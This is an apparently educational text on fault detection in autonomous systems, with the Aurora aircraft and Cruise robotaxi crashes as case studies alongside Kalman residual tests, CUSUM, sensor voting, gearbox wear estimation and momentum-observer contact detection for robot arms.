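The Aurora accident shows that switches can fail to help. On 4 June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing a two-passenger electric aircraft it was developing, which had eight lift motors, at Manassas, Virginia, with no one aboard. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the engineers noticed brief data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds and decided to end the flight. The pilot, in a building beside the airfield, commanded an automatic landing. After the aircraft had descended slightly, its motors went to idle, and it dropped onto the runway and broke its tail booms.

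This aircraft had squat switches and a second touchdown detector based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because a touchdown produces a sudden jolt. The software switched to ground mode if either the switches closed or the jerk passed a threshold. Aurora had set the threshold from vibration measured earlier, but on this flight the airframe resonated and shook the flight controller harder than before. The jerk briefly exceeded the threshold, so the software switched to ground mode.

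Jerk is especially sensitive to fast vibration, so even a modest vibration can produce more jerk than a landing. If acceleration oscillates with amplitude A at a frequency f, the jerk has an amplitude of 2πfA. As an illustration, a touchdown that changes the acceleration by 10 m/s² in a twentieth of a second produces a jerk of 200 m/s³, while a vibration of only 2 m/s² at 30 cycles a second produces 377 m/s³.

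The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, but Aurora had not connected it to the landing logic for this test. The engineers sensibly decided to land when there were signs of trouble, but the landing sequence contained the fault that destroyed the aircraft.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

A drone cannot descend 66 metres in a tenth of a second. Software can reject such an impossible reading by comparing it with a prediction from the drone's recent motion. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, a program that continually estimates quantities such as height and speed, and the uncertainty of each estimate. In the example below, only the height of 66 metres comes from the accident, and the other values are assumptions.

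The filter first predicts the drone's height. If its last estimate was 66.1 metres and the drone is descending at 1 metre per second, the predicted height a tenth of a second later is 66.0 metres. The filter also calculates the uncertainty of this prediction. Here the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, so its square, the variance P, is 0.25 m².

Next comes the reading, z, which gives the residual. Engineers call it the innovation when it comes from a Kalman filter:

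ν = z − predicted height = 0 − 66 = −66 metres.

Whether an innovation is suspiciously large depends on how large innovations normally are. Both the prediction and the lidar contribute error. If the lidar's standard deviation is 0.2 metres, its variance R is 0.04 m², and the innovation's variance is

S = P + R = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 m².

A healthy innovation would therefore typically be about half a metre. Dividing the square of the actual innovation by S gives the squared normalised distance:

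d² = ν² / S = 4,356 / 0.29 ≈ 15,000.

If the filter's model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, d² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and 99.9% of healthy readings give a value below 10.83. The false zero gives a value more than a thousand times higher. At ten readings a second, a test that rejects values above 10.83 would also reject a good reading about every 100 seconds, but this does little harm because the filter can skip one reading and use the next.

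With several sensors, ν becomes a list of innovations and S a covariance matrix, which describes how their errors vary together. The distance is then d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, and the chi-square distribution has one degree of freedom for each reading. Suppose the drone has two height sensors, each as accurate as the lidar above. If both read 1 metre above the prediction, d² is only 3.7, because the prediction could easily be wrong by that much. If one reads 1 metre high and the other 1 metre low, d² is 50, far above the 99.9% threshold of 13.82 for two readings, because no error in the prediction could explain why the sensors disagree.

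The test can also reject correct readings. When a drone crosses the edge of a roof 10 metres high, a working lidar's reading drops by 10 metres, and the test rejects it. Designers might let the filter accept a surprising value once several readings in a row agree, but it would then also accept readings from a lidar stuck at zero.

Rejecting every reading doesn't work for long either. Without corrections, the filter's uncertainty grows, so it accepts a wider range of readings. If the drone relies on an accelerometer whose constant error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the standard deviation of the height estimate reaches about 20 metres after 20 seconds. By then, d² for a zero reading has fallen to about 10.9, and the test accepts the reading soon afterwards. The drone should therefore treat repeated rejections as a sensor fault and switch to another source of height.

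### A detector that bypasses the test

A good filter doesn't protect a drone if the landing detector ignores the filter's output. Suppose the detector stops the motors whenever the lidar reads less than 10 centimetres during a landing. The filter rejects the false zero and keeps its estimate at 66 metres, but the detector reads the zero directly from the lidar and stops the motors.

Such a rule can seem reasonable because a drone's estimated height may be half a metre off at touchdown, which is too inexact to show whether its feet are on the ground. A designer may therefore prefer a raw measurement. Aurora's jerk detector did not use estimated height. Amazon has not disclosed whether the MK30 had a residual test or whether its landing detector bypassed one.

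To fix this, the software could still use the raw measurement to detect touchdown, but only when the filter's estimate put the drone within, say, 3 metres of the ground. This would have stopped a false landing at 66 metres, as long as the filter had rejected the lidar's readings. In Aurora's case, the unused radar altimeter could have provided the height for the same check.

### Slow drift

A residual test detects sudden jumps most easily. If the lidar's reading sinks by a centimetre at each measurement while the drone hovers, each reading is close to the filter's prediction. The filter then moves its estimate slightly towards that reading, so the next one is also close to the prediction. Over several minutes, the estimate can follow the faulty readings all the way down without the test rejecting any of them.

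Detecting this requires a reference that the lidar cannot influence, such as a barometer, which infers height from air pressure. It also helps to accumulate evidence over time. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does so with one line of arithmetic:

g(new) = max(0, g(old) + r − k).

Here r is how far the lidar reads below the barometer, divided by the normal standard deviation of that difference. Subtracting the allowance k, often 0.5, at each step keeps ordinary noise from building up. The test raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold, often 5. A second sum with the sign of r reversed detects lidar readings that are too high.

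Suppose the difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the software compares the sensors once a second, and the lidar's reading starts to fall by 0.1 metres a second. Ignoring noise, the sum grows as follows.

| Time | Lidar error | r | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.2 m | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 s | 0.4 m | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 s | 0.6 m | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 s | 0.8 m | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 | 6.4 |

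The CUSUM raises an alarm after ten seconds, before any single difference has exceeded two standard deviations. A test that compares each difference separately with a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations would take sixteen seconds.

The CUSUM's advantage is larger when the error is small and constant. With independent, normally distributed noise, that single-reading test gives a false alarm about every 1,000 readings and takes about 55 readings on average to detect a constant error of one standard deviation. The CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 940 readings and detects the same error in about 10 on average.

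If the weather lowers the air pressure by one hectopascal (about a thousandth of an atmosphere), the barometer reads roughly 8 metres too high, and the CUSUM will eventually flag a healthy lidar as faulty. This matters less on a short flight in settled weather, and the software can reset the comparison before each take-off.

### Voting and shared faults

Voting is simpler than prediction because the software only has to count how many sensors agree. The voting rule determines which error becomes rare. In the table below, each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly indicating a landing and the same chance of missing a real one, and the sensors fail independently.

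| Rule for stopping the motors | False landing | Missed landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Two of three sensors | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Aurora registered a landing if either the switches or the jerk detector signaled one, so adding the detector made false landing detections more likely. The MK27 reportedly required two of three signals to agree, which keeps both false detections and missed landings rare.

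Voting on a measured value, such as height, also requires at least two sensors to agree closely. BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes a crew climbing out of Limoges who noticed that their two main displays showed different altitudes. They checked the standby altimeter, which differed significantly from both. With three different values there was no majority, and the pilots decided to keep climbing and look for the fault once in cruise.

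The more serious weakness is the assumption of independence. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million if their faults are unrelated. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's faults have a shared cause that disables both, such as a bad software update or a common power supply. Shared faults then occur once in 10,000 uses. The remaining faults coincide less than once in a million, so the total is

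0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000. The pair is roughly a hundred times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests. A third identical sensor hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three. Engineers call these common-cause faults, and the main defence is to use sensors that work on different principles and run separate software. Dust that confuses a lidar is unlikely to close a metal switch.

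A fault in the program that chooses between sensors can make the backups unusable. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a drone that could navigate by camera or by alternatives such as GPS. The same module handled visual navigation and the logic for switching to a backup, so when it developed a fault, the drone could not switch to the other available sources.

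Drones that run the same software also share its faults. If each MK30 had an independent one in 1,000 chance of a false landing, two consecutive flights would both end that way one time in a million. Two crashes four minutes apart therefore pointed to a common cause, and the sensible response was to suspect every drone with that update. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reasoned the same way after two MK30s hit the same crane within minutes of each other, calling it a sign of "a systemic problem", according to FLYING.

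### Evidence for an irreversible action

If a landing detector misses a landing, the motors run for a few more seconds. But if it registers a landing at 66 metres, the motors stop and the drone hits the ground about 3.7 seconds later, at up to 130 km/h if air resistance is ignored. Software should therefore need much stronger evidence to stop the motors than to take actions it can quickly reverse, such as skipping a doubtful reading or pausing a descent.

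A drone can wait for stronger evidence that it has landed. Requiring signs of a landing to last a full second would probably have saved Aurora's aircraft, since the vibration exceeded the threshold only briefly, but it would not help if a lidar kept reading zero.

A better method is to try a small, reversible version of the action first. The software could reduce thrust by 10% for half a second, then restore it. A drone on the ground would stay still, while a hovering drone would accelerate downwards at about 1 m/s², which an accelerometer can detect. It would sink 12 centimetres and reach half a metre per second before the thrust was restored. This check doesn't depend on lidar or on knowing the height.

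Designers can also make the shutdown easier to reverse. An accelerometer on a drone standing on the ground registers the normal 1 g, but in free fall it registers almost zero. A program that checked for this after stopping the motors could restart them. If they regained full thrust after one second, the drone would have fallen 5 metres. With a maximum thrust of one and a half times its weight, it would need another 10 metres to stop. A drone falling from 66 metres would have more than enough height to recover, provided it has not tumbled and its motors can restart that quickly.

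Human commands need similar checks. Another AAIB investigation concerned a Phoenix Wings Orca drone with two remote pilots, one of them a safety pilot. Because of a software bug and a loss of synchronisation, the safety pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. Once the drone came within range of that controller, its motors lost power, its emergency parachute was disabled, and it fell from 60 metres. A rule against disarming in flight would need an exception for emergencies, but the exception could require a second, deliberate command and leave the parachute working.

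A detector that requires every sensor to agree that the drone has landed will sometimes leave the propellers spinning on the ground, where they can injure someone. The MK30's propellers are more exposed than its predecessor's. The drone also can't postpone the decision indefinitely, because its battery is draining. Stopping the motors in the air is sometimes right. The operator of the Variant 4J drone tried and failed to regain accurate control, confirmed that the drone had not strayed over a populated area, and only then ended the flight and let it fall.

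## The Cruise robotaxi that misread its own collision

A driverless car that has just hit something needs strong evidence that it is safe to move again, because someone may be underneath. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, started again almost at once, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It started again because its software had detected the collision but got the cause wrong. A few seconds later, the software detected a problem with a wheel and stopped the car because it got the cause of that problem wrong too.

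Most of the technical detail comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the crash. Its analysis is an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise supplied the data, and the public version omits many software details.

### The crash second by second

The Cruise car, an adapted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody aboard, set off beside a human-driven Nissan when a traffic light turned green. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking first, and its driver later fled. The times below count from the Cruise car's first contact with her.

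| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian while the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands it to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her, which triggers the anti-lock brakes |
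| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | Traction control intervenes because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch at the left rear wheel puts the car into a "degraded state" |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. During the pullover that followed, the car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

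Cruise's collision software registered a contact when a combination of sensor signals passed a threshold, and it correctly registered this one. It then sorted the object into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users. It put anything it could not classify into the second group, so it responded as if the car had hit a person, even though it had lost track of the pedestrian.

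The error came in the next step, when the software determined which side of the car had been hit, based on where the tracking program had placed nearby objects just before the impact. The lidar's view of the pedestrian was mostly blocked, and it detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but the software rated a side impact as less severe and commanded a pullover.

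This step depended on the same tracking that had just failed. Exponent found that tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. The robotaxi's front wheel running over her was evidence independent of the tracking, and it does not fit well with a side collision.

### One signal, several causes

During the pullover, the left rear wheel was on the pedestrian's leg and turned at a different speed from the other three. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, quoted in The Autopian (2024), a diagnostic program indicated "a failed wheel speed sensor", and the car stopped. Otherwise, it could have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres) looking for a place to pull over.

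Engineers distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault isolation, which establishes what it is. Comparing the four wheels is a good way to detect a fault, but it can't isolate the cause, because any of several faults can make one wheel's reading differ from the rest. More tests help because n yes-or-no tests have 2ⁿ possible patterns of results (eight for three tests), and software can distinguish two causes only if they produce different patterns.

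The table shows typical patterns for four possible causes.

| Cause | Wheel reading differs | Car is harder to move | Car body jolts upwards | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed speed sensor | Yes | No | No | The sensor's electrical self-test |
| Flat tyre | Yes | Slightly | No | Tyre pressure |
| Locked brake | Yes | Yes | No | Brake pressure |
| Person or object under the wheel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Side camera, or someone at the scene |

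The Cruise car had recorded more than the wheel mismatch. Traction control had intervened two seconds earlier because the pedestrian's body was holding the car back, which a failed speed sensor on a rear wheel would not do. A Cruise engineer who studied the remote-assistance data that night noticed vertical movement in the video. The wide-angle left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. Only the last row of the table fits all of this evidence. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and real readings are noisier than the table's yes-or-no entries, but the software could have ruled out a lone sensor failure.

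The likely cause of a mismatch also depends on what has just happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in ordinary driving a wheel-speed sensor fails 100 times as often as an object gets caught under the car. A mismatch then probably means a failed sensor. Now suppose that the car has just hit a person-sized object, and that 10% of such collisions leave the object under the car while 1% damage a wheel-speed sensor. If both causes produce a mismatch equally reliably, a trapped object is now ten times as likely as a failed sensor. A diagnostic program should therefore take account of a collision six seconds earlier.

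Software doesn't have to identify the cause if all the remaining possible causes call for the same response. Stopping was acceptable for all four causes in the table. Pulling over would have been reasonable with a failed sensor or a flat tyre, but it was disastrous with a person under the car.

Cruise ranked degraded states from 1 to 5 by how much driving ability the car had left, and the car's response depended on the rank. In state 3, it could still pull over. In state 4, it slowed gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections, and in state 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. Exponent describes the car's response to the wheel mismatch as an immediate stop. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, thinks it was a gradual one, which fits the three seconds the car took. The scale was a poor guide to whether the car should move,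 because it measured what the car could still do. If the program had rated the fault as state 3, the car might have continued to pull over with the pedestrian underneath.

### When a car should pull over

A stopped car is a hazard to traffic behind it, so the case for pulling over is strong on a fast road. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 27 metres from 25 mph, the limit on this street. Stranded robotaxis had also blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced Cruise's design.

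Pulling over is only useful if it puts the car somewhere safer. This car was already in the outermost lane, with a cycle lane to its right. Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed there even though it had misread the impact. Koopman argues that maps will always contain errors and that a car has to be safe despite them.

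The hardest requirement is to know who is under and around the car. The Autopian compares the Cruise car to a baby that has not yet learned that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Tracking programs normally delete an object some time after the sensors stop detecting it, or their maps would fill up with things that had moved away. But if a person disappears close to the car, where its sensors have blind spots, it is safer for the software to treat the space as occupied until a sensor shows that it is empty.

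Zoox, another robotaxi company, had the same problem. On 8 May 2025 a person on an electric scooter ran into a Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it, according to Carrier Management (2025). The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the defect that could make a stopped or very slow Zoox car set off after losing track of someone lying next to it. A separate Zoox system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but such an alert protects the person on the ground only if the car waits for the staff to look.

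Cruise's car moved off after the collision without waiting for a person to check what had happened. According to Koopman's reconstruction, remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one operator saw her thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and that another saw the car already pulling over. Neither operator gave Quinn Emanuel an interview. According to a message from Cruise's chief operating officer, transcribed in Luu's notes on the report, staff connected after the car had moved. On either account, waiting about ten seconds would probably have given a person the chance to see the images before the car moved.

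Koopman recommends a brief wait like this after any collision. He also argues that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. He considers the term "minimal risk condition" misleading in these situations because pulling over to reach one can be more dangerous than staying put.

### Who was responsible for what

Quinn Emanuel's report emphasises that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but says that robotaxis must respond reasonably to other people's mistakes, which are bound to happen. The report's reasoning also applies to the pullover, since the car would not have dragged her without it. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault for the accident, but this does not excuse what the Cruise car did after it stopped.

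Exponent concludes that the Cruise car's collision with her may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculates that the car would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise her there before braking.

Koopman makes a good case that the Cruise car should have been more cautious before that deadline. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The Nissan then hit her in view of the car's cameras, about two seconds before the deadline, and the car did not slow down. Even slightly earlier braking would have reduced the force of the impact. There is less to dispute about the dragging, since Exponent itself writes that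 an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The focus on the Nissan also affected what Cruise told reporters and regulators. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise still kept telling reporters that day that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. It showed, or tried to show, regulators a video of the whole crash, but connection problems may have kept them from seeing all of it, and Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the omission.

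### The recall

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise did not pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October.

By then Cruise had estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance would be about 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one in 100 million. The single crash is therefore weak evidence for the higher rate.

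The recall covered the software in 950 cars. A defect could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report describes the remedy only as a change to the collision software, so it is unclear whether Cruise improved how the software located impacts or made staying still the default. The second would have been the more robust fix, because it would also protect people in collisions that the software still misread.

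Cruise put the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in the others before they returned to driverless service. By January 2025, when NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation, the company had stopped operating.

### A rule to stay still

If Cruise's cars had stayed still after every unexplained contact until a person had checked the camera images, contacts with pedestrians would have caused very few of these stops. NHTSA counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, or no more than about one per million miles.

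Bumps from kerbs, potholes and litter would trigger the rule more often. If a car had one unexplained contact every 50,000 miles, which is only a guess, the rule would cause 200 to 2,000 stops for each dangerous event in Cruise's estimate. If a remote worker took two minutes to clear the car each time, those stops would block lanes for a total of about 7 to 67 hours. Even at the lower estimated rate of dangerous events, the rule would prevent more harm than it caused as long as fewer than one stop in 2,000 led to an equally serious crash. That seems likely on a city street with 25 mph traffic and the stopped car's hazard lights on, but it is much less certain on a motorway.

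The rule would need exceptions for a car that is on fire or stopped on a railway crossing. It would also let anyone immobilise a robotaxi by kicking it, at least until a remote worker had checked the car. These are drawbacks, but a short delay is usually easier to put right than an injury.

A Waymo robotaxi followed roughly this sequence in January 2026, after it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. It braked from 17 mph and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to NTSB findings reported by the Santa Monica Daily Press. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

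That was an easier case, because the child had visibly moved away. A remote worker may be no better than the software at seeing under a car, and may also misjudge what has happened. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the morning after the crash, remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". If the cameras can't show that the space under the car is empty, the car has to stay where it is until someone at the scene has looked.

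## Industrial robot arms: gear wear and unexpected contact

Responding to a collision is simpler for a factory robot arm than for a robotaxi, because the arm stands on a fixed base, usually behind a fence, and can nearly always stop where it is and apply its brakes. Its joint gears also wear slowly enough that the owner normally has time to plan a repair, unless changes in temperature or load hide the wear.

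### How a joint gearbox wears

Each joint has an electric motor that turns quickly with little torque, and a gearbox that converts this into slow movement with high torque, often at a ratio of about 100 to 1. Gear teeth and bearings shed metal particles into the lubricant as they rub, and the particles speed up the wear. Rougher surfaces usually increase friction, so the motor draws more current to make the same movement. Robots already measure motor current and joint angle to control the arm, so a program can track friction without new sensors.

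Worn teeth also fit together more loosely. This free play, called backlash, lets the motor turn slightly before the arm follows. One arcminute of play (a sixtieth of a degree) in the base joint lets a tool two metres away move by 0.6 millimetres, which matters for laser welding but not for stacking boxes. The angle sensor is usually on the motor's side of the gearbox, so it does not measure the arm's position directly. *Nonlinear Identification of Backlash in Robot Transmissions*, by Hovland, Hanssen and colleagues at the robot maker ABB and Linköping University, reports that robot makers traditionally measured backlash by hand before delivery, and describes a way to identify it automatically.

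A damaged gear tooth causes a small knock each time it meets another tooth, at a frequency that depends on the gear's speed. An accelerometer on the joint can detect these knocks. But a working arm keeps speeding up and slowing down, which spreads the knocks over a range of frequencies, so the measurement works best during a test movement at constant speed.

### Telling wear from heat and load

Constant speed also makes friction easy to calculate. When a joint passes through the same position in both directions, the motor torque equals gravity plus friction one way and gravity minus friction the other. If the two torques are 60 and 36 newton-metres, friction is half their difference, 12 newton-metres, and gravity is their average, 48 newton-metres.

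Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, used constant-speed measurements of this kind to track friction during accelerated wear tests. In these tests, described in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, a robot runs continuously under high load for several months or years until it fails. Unknown variations in temperature and load changed friction more than wear did. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever friction passed a fixed threshold, most alarms would therefore be caused by cold lubricant or heavy parts.

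Measuring friction at several speeds helps separate the effects of heat and wear, because each changes with speed in a different way. Warm lubricant is thinner, which greatly reduces friction at high speed but can slightly increase it at low speed, where a thin film lets the metal surfaces touch. The table gives invented figures for these effects in one joint, in newton-metres.

| Change | Friction at slow test speed | Friction at fast test speed |
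|---|---|---|
| Lubricant 10 °C warmer | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| One unit of wear | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Suppose that after six months, friction has risen by 2.4 at the slow speed and fallen by 1.0 at the fast one. The fast test alone would suggest that the gearbox had improved. If T is the warming in steps of 10 °C and W is the wear, the two measurements give

0.2T + 1.0W = 2.4
−1.0T + 0.5W = −1.0

The solution is T = 2 and W = 2, so the lubricant is 20 °C warmer and the joint has two units of wear. If the load were also unknown, a measurement at a third speed would be needed. The ratio of heat's effect on friction to wear's effect must also differ clearly between the speeds, or a small measurement error would produce a large error in the estimated wear.

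This method needs a friction model that covers speed, temperature and load. LINK-SIC, a research centre at Linköping University, reports that its researchers built one from data collected in ABB's laboratory, and that it predicted joint friction considerably better than earlier published models. A simpler alternative is to repeat one short test movement with the same load, after the same warm-up, and compare each result with that joint's own history. This keeps speed, temperature and load constant, so their effects don't have to be modelled. However, each test takes the robot out of production for about a minute, and the same warm-up may leave the lubricant colder in winter than in summer.

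The relevant temperature is that of the lubricant inside the gearbox, where robots often have no sensor. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (2026) addresses this with an observer, a program that estimates a quantity from other measurements. A simple heat balance illustrates the basic idea. If friction produces 60 watts of heat and the gearbox warms by half a degree for each watt it has to shed, the lubricant eventually settles 30 °C above room temperature. A worn gearbox produces more heat, so a monitor that corrects friction for the higher temperature may remove part of the evidence of wear. The monitor should therefore also check whether the joint runs hotter than it used to for the same work.

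Accelerated tests are the best evidence available, but each one is expensive and produces only one or a few failed gearboxes, too few to show how much healthy gearboxes differ. High loads may also cause different damage than ten years of light work would. Nentwich (2022), a Munich dissertation, evaluated a monitoring system on several sets of accelerated-wear data and found that it could detect different gearbox defects automatically. A factory would also need to know how many false alarms such a system gave across hundreds of healthy robots.

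### Remaining useful life

Industrial robots have been serviced on fixed schedules or after breakdowns, with little regard to their actual condition, according to Bittencourt's thesis, *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*. With an estimate of wear, the owner can instead repair each joint when it needs it. To do this, the owner needs to know the joint's remaining useful life, which is the time until it no longer does its job well enough.

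The simplest estimate of a joint's remaining life extends its wear trend to a limit. If the wear score is 40, the limit is 70, and the score is rising by 3 points a month, the joint has about ten months left. If that rate has a standard error of 0.6 points a month, its 95% range is about 1.8 to 4.2, which gives a remaining life of about 7 to 16 months. The range is lopsided because the remaining life is 30 points divided by the rate. The real uncertainty is larger, since the limit is partly a guess and wear often speeds up towards the end.

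The range matters more than the ten-month estimate for the owner's decision. If the factory shuts down for maintenance in six months, the chance that the joint reaches its limit first is about 0.04%, so it makes sense to wait. If the shutdown is in eight months, the chance is about 11%. Suppose a breakdown would cost €100,000, and repairing the joint before the shutdown would cost €8,000 more than repairing it during the shutdown. Waiting then has an expected cost of about €11,000, so the earlier repair is the better choice. The owner can also postpone the decision and measure again next month, which will narrow the range.

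A robot that is slowly losing precision from gear wear can finish its shift, perhaps at a lower speed. An immediate stop is justified if the wear suddenly accelerates, or if the gearbox might break while the arm is holding something up. A joint's brake normally acts on the motor shaft, so if the gear teeth shear off, the brake no longer holds the arm. Cutting the power would not make that arm safe, and workers would have to support it before going near it.

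### Detecting contact without a force sensor

An arm must respond within milliseconds when it touches a person. Some arms have torque sensors in every joint, but these add cost. The generalised momentum observer needs only motor torques and joint angles. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) credits this method to De Luca and Mattone in 2003. The observer is a residual test, like the drone's comparison of a height reading with a prediction, but it compares the arm's momentum with the momentum the motors should have produced.

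The derivation starts from the equation of motion:

M(q)a + C(q,v)v + g(q) + f = τ + τₑ

Here q, v and a are lists of the joints' angles, speeds and accelerations. M is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in each position. Cv covers centrifugal and Coriolis effects, through which one joint's movement pushes on another. The vector g is the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity, f is friction, τ is the torque from the motors, and τₑ is the torque from contact with outside objects.

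In principle, a program could solve this equation directly for τₑ. It would need the accelerations, though, and robots normally measure only angles. Calculating acceleration from angles means differentiating twice, which greatly amplifies noise. The observer avoids this by using the generalised momentum, p = M(q)v. Its rate of change is

dp/dt = Ma + (dM/dt)v

The equation of motion supplies Ma, and with the usual choice of C, dM/dt equals C + Cᵀ. Substituting both removes the acceleration:

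dp/dt = τ + τₑ + Cᵀv − g − f

Everything on the right except τₑ is measured or comes from the model. The observer adds up the known terms over time and compares the sum with the actual momentum. Its output is the residual r:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀv − g − f + r) ds ]

K is the gain, a positive number for each joint, in units of one over seconds. The residual also appears inside the integral, and this makes it settle instead of growing without limit. Differentiating the formula shows how it behaves:

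dr/dt = K(τₑ − r)

If nothing touches the arm and the model is exact, r stays at zero. After a contact, r approaches the external torque, reaching 63% of it after a time of 1/K. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) gives the same formula for robots in which several limbs carry one platform.

The pattern of residuals also helps locate the contact. A push on the forearm loads the joints between the forearm and the base, but not the wrist. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) uses this pattern to identify which link was hit. A force that points through a joint's axis produces no torque there, so the contact does not show up in that joint's residual.

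### How model error limits detection

No model is exact. If δ is the combined error in the modelled friction, gravity and inertia, the residual follows

dr/dt = K(τₑ + δ − r)

so r settles at τₑ + δ. The observer cannot distinguish a contact from a model error of the same size, and the alarm threshold has to be higher than the largest error expected without contact.

Suppose a joint's friction model may be wrong by 12 newton-metres, and the weight of the gripped part has been entered as 1 kilogram too low, which at a distance of 1.2 metres adds another 12. The total error can reach 24 newton-metres, so the designer sets the alarm threshold at 30 to leave room for noise. With no error, a contact force 0.8 metres from the joint triggers the alarm at 30/0.8, or about 38 newtons. If the full error opposes the contact, the external torque has to reach 54 newton-metres, which takes about 67 newtons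 at the same distance. At 0.2 metres from the joint, it takes 270 newtons, roughly the weight of a 27-kilogram object.

According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), 50 newtons is below the pain threshold of every body part that researchers at the University of Mainz tested. The arm in the example could press on someone harder than that without raising an alarm.

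A higher gain makes the residual respond faster but doesn't reduce the error. It also increases sensitivity to noise and model mismatch (*Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation*, 2026). In extreme cases this leads to false contact alarms, according to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), which adds inertial sensors to try to avoid the trade-off.

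Gear wear makes unexpected contact harder to detect. If a worn joint gains 10 newton-metres of friction that the model leaves out, the arm will either stop for contacts that never happened or need a higher detection threshold. A monitor could subtract any slowly changing part of the residual, since wear develops much more slowly than a collision, but it would also subtract the force of the arm slowly squeezing a person. Updating the friction model from regular test movements is safer, so the measurements used to predict the gearbox's life also help keep contact detection sensitive.

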